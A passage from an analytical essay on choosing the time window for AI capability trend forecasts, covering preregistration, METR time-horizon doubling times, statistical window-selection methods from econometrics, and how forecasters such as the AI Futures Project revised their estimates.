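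In its public summary of the work, Epoch AI says a doubled pace can be reliably detected within two to three months but does not mention the false alarms. In the paper, however, Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc, recommend it only for flagging cases that need investigation, and suggest sequential tests as an improvement. Epoch AI also notes that a real acceleration may be gradual, while the simulation had a single sharp break.

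### A registered study of AI prices

Zhu's study is a registered AI trend analysis, although it measures prices, not capability. Zhu estimated price changes within short overlapping windows and joined them into one series. The registration included window lengths of 7, 13 and 25 months. In the revised version of November 2026, quality-adjusted prices fall by 39% a year with the 13-month window, which Zhu uses for the main result, and by 27% with the 7-month window, but rise by 6% with the 25-month window. Only the 13-month estimate has an interval that excludes zero. The estimates aren't quite comparable, because longer windows need more data before they give a first estimate, and the 25-month series covers only the first half of 2026.

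The choice of window mattered even more for another result. Developers charge by the token, a small unit of text, but reasoning models use more tokens per task, so the price of a completed task can rise while the price per token falls. In the first version of the paper, from September 2026, Zhu compared the two prices using the longest window that left at least 12 monthly points in common. Zhu had stated this rule in advance, and it selected a seven-month window. The price per task rose relative to the price per token by a factor of about 2.7 a year, and the interval only just excluded no change.

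The estimate changed sign with the 13-month window. Zhu reported this but did not count it as evidence, because only five monthly changes remained. The revised version withdraws the original claim. Its estimates, in log points a year, are +0.79 at seven months and −0.48 at 13, and all the intervals include zero. The rule had prevented Zhu from choosing a window for the result it gave, but the result still depended on the window. A registration should therefore include at least one alternative window and state what the analyst will conclude if the results differ.

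Zhu also changed the end of the main window used in the original analysis. The August 2026 prices came almost entirely from live web pages, while earlier ones came from archived copies. As a result, 286 of July's 295 price listings disappeared in August and 233 of August's 242 were new. Among the 203 models with a price in both months, the median change was zero. Under a rule Zhu had set for deciding whether to keep the month, August qualified, but Zhu overrode the rule and ended the window in July. This reduced the estimated price fall from 52% a year to 40%.

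This was probably the right decision, since the August movement seems to come from the new data source. But Zhu made it after seeing how the August data changed the estimate, and readers might not have known that without the registration and the published log. They can now compare both figures. The paper also shows that starting one month later, in February 2025, would lower the estimate further, to 35%.

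### When the plan no longer fits

Analysts can still change their plan after registering it, and registration makes those changes visible. Some researchers object that registration is too rigid for a field in which benchmarks and types of model change every year, but analysts can prepare for likely changes in advance, as in the model registration's provision for a new task suite. They can also explore the data however they like, as long as they report the results as exploratory.

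A registered window can also become outdated. A trend that starts in 2024 may be a poor basis for forecasting progress in 2029. The registration can therefore give the window an expiry date and schedule reviews, for instance every January. At each review, the analyst may choose a new window but should keep reporting the trend from the old one for another year, so readers can see how much of any change comes from the switch. The review dates must also be fixed in advance, because an analyst who reviews the window only after a surprise is again choosing it after seeing the data.

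When a model is so unusual that waiting for the next review makes no sense, the analyst can register a new window immediately and test it on later models. For example, on 8 April 2026, the day after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, someone could have registered a prediction that Anthropic's next top models would stay above the old trend line, and by how much. The test would have had to exclude Mythos Preview because it prompted the prediction. The models released between then and November would have provided a fair test.

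## Which window should a forecast use when none was fixed in advance?

Most forecasts of AI progress use a window that nobody registered in advance. Testing for a break in the trend doesn't show which data predict best, though the standard approach is to discard everything before a break if there is one. The pace may have changed too little for older scores to make the forecast worse, and a test on a dozen scores may miss a change large enough to spoil it. Even when a break is real, the best window for forecasting can include data from before it.

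### Why older data can help

The economists Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, write the expected squared error of a forecast as

σ² × (1 + B + E)

Here σ² is the scatter of individual scores around the trend, which no choice of window can reduce. B is the squared bias from including data with the old slope, and E is the error from estimating a line with few points. Moving the start of the window further back before the break never reduces B but usually reduces E. An older observation is worth including if it lowers E by more than it raises B.

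Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a new record comes every three months, scores scatter by half a doubling, and the doubling time is six months. The pace then rises, and the four latest records lie on the new, steeper line. The table shows the typical error (root mean square), in doublings, of the trend forecast for one year after the newest record.

| Records in the window | Pace unchanged | Pace rose 1.4 times | Pace doubled |
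|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (all on the new line) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

If the pace rose by a factor of 1.4, the best window has seven records, three of them from before the change. Even if the pace doubled, a window that includes one record from before the change does better than one with only the four records after it. Dropping that fifth record helps only if the pace rose by a factor of more than about 2.6.

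Pesaran and Timmermann show that data from before the change are more useful when the change was small, when few observations have followed it, and when scores became noisier after it. METR's newest time horizons are among its least certain, while on the ECI the earliest scores are the more uncertain ones, so there is more reason to use old data when forecasting time horizons than when forecasting the ECI. This reasoning assumes that the pace doesn't change again before the forecast date, and no choice of window protects against another change.

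### Plot every start date

In practice, the analyst knows neither the date nor the size of the change. A specification curve, which shows how an estimate varies across reasonable versions of an analysis, is a good place to start:

1. Set a minimum number of data points. Pesaran and Timmermann recommend at least two to three per coefficient, which means four to six for a straight line.
2. Fit the line from every start date that leaves enough points.
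3. Plot each doubling time, with its interval, against the start date.

The choice of window hardly matters if the curve is flat. If the curve drops sharply at one date, the faster trend depends on excluding the model that left the window at that date.

A later start doesn't always give a faster trend. METR's January 2026 comparison of its old and new task suites lists new horizons for six of the 11 record-setting models: two versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A line through all six gives a doubling time of 137 days, the last five give 112, and the last four give 120. The last three, too few by the rule above, give 158. These are not METR's own estimates, because the list has no records from 2024.

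The start date also determines which part of the time-horizon scale the line covers. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

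The frontier crossed most of this easy stretch in 2024, so METR's doubling time of 88.6 days since 2024 probably overstates how fast horizons grow beyond it. Starting the trend with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 60-minute horizon, avoids this problem. The resulting doubling time of 120 days may be a better guide to the next few doublings, but it is based on only four models.

### Score each window on later data

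Cross-validation asks which start date would have produced the best forecasts so far. Pesaran and Timmermann's version works like this:

1. Set aside the latest part of the data. They use the last quarter in their simulations.
2. For each start date, fit a line up to the first reserved point and forecast that point.
3. Add the point to the data, refit and forecast the next one. Continue to the end.
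4. Average the squared errors for each start date, and choose the date with the smallest average.
5. Fit the chosen window to all the data, including the reserved points, and make the forecast.

Epoch's expanding-window validation compared curves in much the same way, but here the start date varies instead of the curve. It is hard to choose how much data to reserve for testing. Reserving a long stretch favours windows that used to work well, while with a short one the ranking depends largely on luck. For example, reserving a quarter of METR's 11 records leaves only about three forecasts to score.

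### Average the forecasts

An analyst who can't tell which window is best can make a forecast from every admissible start date and average the results, weighting them equally or in inverse proportion to each window's past squared error. For time horizons, it is better to average the logarithms, because the window with the fastest trend dominates an ordinary average when the forecast is distant.

Pesaran and Timmermann compared these methods on artificial series of 100 to 200 observations. Without a break, a line through all the data did best, but averaging over windows with equal weights raised the squared error by only two or three percent. In one experiment with a small break, averages that did not estimate the break date gave the best forecasts. When that break was larger, estimating its date first and then cross-validating worked better. The date of a break is even harder to estimate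 in METR's far shorter series, which is an argument for averaging.

Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, fit one line to all the data but give each period between breaks its own weight. In their simulations, this reduced the squared forecast error. In a trend of AI progress, older models would still steady the slope but count less than recent ones.

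### The best-scoring window is also the result of a search

Cross-validation is a reasonable way to choose a window, but the winner's curse applies here too, so the chosen window's past score overstates how accurate its forecasts will be.

Economists have had the same problem choosing windows for exchange-rate forecasts. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, list studies of monthly data that used windows of 93, 120 and 216 observations. They warn that a researcher may try many window sizes, report the one that makes a model look good and use a significance test that doesn't account for the search. But a researcher who tries only one arbitrary window may miss real predictive ability.

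Their remedy is to test every window size. For each size R, they calculate a statistic ΔL(R), which measures how much better one model forecasts than another relative to the noise. They then use either the largest value or the average:

max |ΔL(R)|  or  average of |ΔL(R)|

Both need their own cutoffs that account for all the windows tried. Rossi and Inoue recommend trying window sizes from 15% to 85% of the sample, and fixing these limits so that researchers can't search over them too. When they re-examined exchange-rate models this way, they found much stronger evidence that the models could forecast, so accounting for a search doesn't always weaken a claim.

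Someone who claims that an accelerating curve predicts AI progress better than a straight line could use the same approach. But the published cutoffs are for large samples. With 11 records, the recommended range runs from two models to nine, and two are too few to test a line. A null simulation that repeats the whole choice of window would be safer than using those cutoffs.

### METR's three windows as forecasts

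We can check the windows against later models using METR's January 2026 doubling times. The forecasts below start from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes on 24 November 2025. The combined forecast averages the three windows' forecasts equally on a logarithmic scale, which is equivalent to using a doubling time of 125 days.

| Window starts in | 5 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
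|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6.9 hours | 8.6 hours | 22 hours |
| 2023 | 7.9 hours | 10.9 hours | 45 hours |
| 2024 | 9.4 hours | 15.2 hours | 124 hours |
| Equal weights | 8.0 hours | 11.2 hours | 50 hours |
| METR's later estimate | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | About 17 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) | |

Both later models exceeded every forecast, and the 2024 window came closest. The shortfall would be larger if Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon included METR's March correction, as the later estimates do. If the correction cut that horizon by 20%, the maximum reduction for recent models, the 2024 window would have forecast 7.6 hours for February and 12.2 hours for April.

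This is weak evidence for the short window. METR's wide interval for Opus 4.6 includes every February forecast, even after the correction, and the April value is above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements. The later measurements are also incomplete. METR prioritises models whose risks it is assessing, and its tracker had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

Weights based on these two results would be unstable. With weights inversely proportional to squared error, the 2024 window gets 79% of the weight if we start from 320 minutes, but only 62% if we apply the full correction. Equal weights are cruder but don't depend on two noisy scores.

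The forecasts differ much more by the end of the year, and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra had to choose between them in January. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might recently have been faster. The 2024 window implied about 62 hours on METR's old task suite, so she effectively gave that window a weight of about one sixth.

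After Opus 4.6 came out, she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours, more than four times her forecast from about a month earlier. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. Her reasons included that the model had succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours. Still, if she had given the faster trend more weight in January, her forecast would have needed a smaller revision.

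### How modelling choices affect the newest points

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that analysis choices affected time horizon estimates most for Claude Opus 4.6, which was closest to the limit of the task suite.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Count every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
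| Adjust for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the second row, better performance shortens the horizon, which looks paradoxical. METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the curve flatter. Few tasks are long enough to constrain the other end, so the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Fitting other reasonable curves reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

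When task lengths are measured with error, the longest are likely to be overestimates. METR calculates that 80% of individual human completion times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. To correct for these errors, it added extra noise to the data, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. METR stresses that the result is very uncertain. The private-task estimate is lower mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public optimisation tasks, and Anthropic says it did not train the model on them.

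These adjustments change a short trend more than a long one. Adjusting for errors in task lengths hardly changed the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so it mainly lowers the latest points on the trend. For a line drawn from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the adjustment lengthens the doubling time from 97 days to 118. For a line from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the doubling time rises only from 138 days to 151.

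Most of METR's alternatives shortened the recent 50% horizons, but ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. METR's alternatives generally stayed within its existing confidence intervals, and METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis.

### Why AI Futures chose four months

In April 2026, two members of the AI Futures Project shortened their estimates of the current doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo changed his from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland changed his from 5.5 to 4.5. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives three reasons: METR's new task suite showed a faster trend than the old one, new models had continued the fast trend since 2024, and the group had further analysed the existing data.

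The new suite is a better measure, but switching to it isn't evidence that progress had recently sped up, because the switch also changed the estimates for old models. The new models are more relevant evidence, although they included Opus 4.6, whose estimate has a very wide interval. The update doesn't describe the further analysis in enough detail for readers to assess it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland cited the fast trend since 2024, but their new estimates are slower, with doubling times of about 122 and 137 days. METR's doubling time is 89 days since 2024 and 131 days since 2023. Together with other changes, the new estimates moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

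The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) corrected another estimate because its last point was a surprise. In surveys, Anthropic's employees had estimated that AI made coding 1.25 times as fast at the start of a seven-month period and four times as fast at the end, so the gain beyond normal speed had doubled about every two months. The update lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. The correction requires judgement, but using the uncorrected figure would in effect have extrapolated the surprise.

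### The case for a short window

A short window is better if something lasting changed how developers improve their models. Older data would then describe a method of development that companies no longer use, and adding more of them would make the estimate more precise but leave it biased. Reasoning models are a plausible example of such a change, and the ECI's faster growth continued after analysts had identified it.

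Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes doubling times of roughly 3.5 months in 2025, followed by a large but unreliable jump in early 2026. It also reports first-hand observations of AI systems completing easily checked software tasks that would take people months or years. These demonstrations are useful evidence because they don't depend on a few tasks at the limit of METR's suite.

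METR's November report on Anthropic gives some reason to expect fast progress to last. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no evidence of major limits on algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but had no confidence in that conclusion. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, a forecast based mostly on those years would be too low, and comparing later growth with them would exaggerate the speed-up.

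### The case for a long window

The main argument for a long window is that METR's data are too noisy to show the pace over short periods. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the models came out 15 months apart and Sonnet was clearly more capable. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the leading models of 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. A slope fitted to that year alone depends heavily on those tasks.

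A cause of faster growth may also be temporary. Developers can quickly increase the computation they use for reinforcement learning while it is a small part of their budget, but not once it is a large part. Growth could then return to its old rate from a higher level. This is a good reason to include a window with slower growth in a forecast, though growth in record ECI scores had not slowed by November 2026.

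Some critics object to projecting the benchmark trend at all. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is useful evidence about real work, but a few months is also a short window. METR's November evaluations also suggest that progress may not carry over fully to tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

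For a forecast made without a registered window, about four months is a reasonable central doubling time for METR's 50% horizon. It is close to the equal-weight average, the trend since 2023 and the four-model estimate for 2025, although all of these share data. The 2019 and 2024 windows are useful as slower and faster alternatives. A forecast for real work also needs evidence of how well the benchmark represents that work, which no choice of start date can provide.

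### What a trend claim should state

A published doubling time or slope should come with at least the following:

- The measure, its version and the rule for which models count.
- The first and last dates and the number of models in the fit.
- The reason for the start date, and whether the analyst chose it before seeing the newest scores.
- An interval and the sources of uncertainty it covers.
- The result from at least one earlier and one later start date.
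- For a forecast, the starting value, the target date and any weights.

A forecast can state most of this in a few sentences, as in this example: "On METR's January 2026 task suite, before the March correction, the 50% time horizon of 11 record-setting models doubled every 131 days from March 2023 to November 2025. The interval of 107 to 161 days reflects uncertainty from the choice of tasks and runs, but not from the choice of start date, which was set by calendar year. METR chose the window after seeing the scores. Starting in 2019 gives a doubling time of 197 days, and starting in 2024 gives 89 days."
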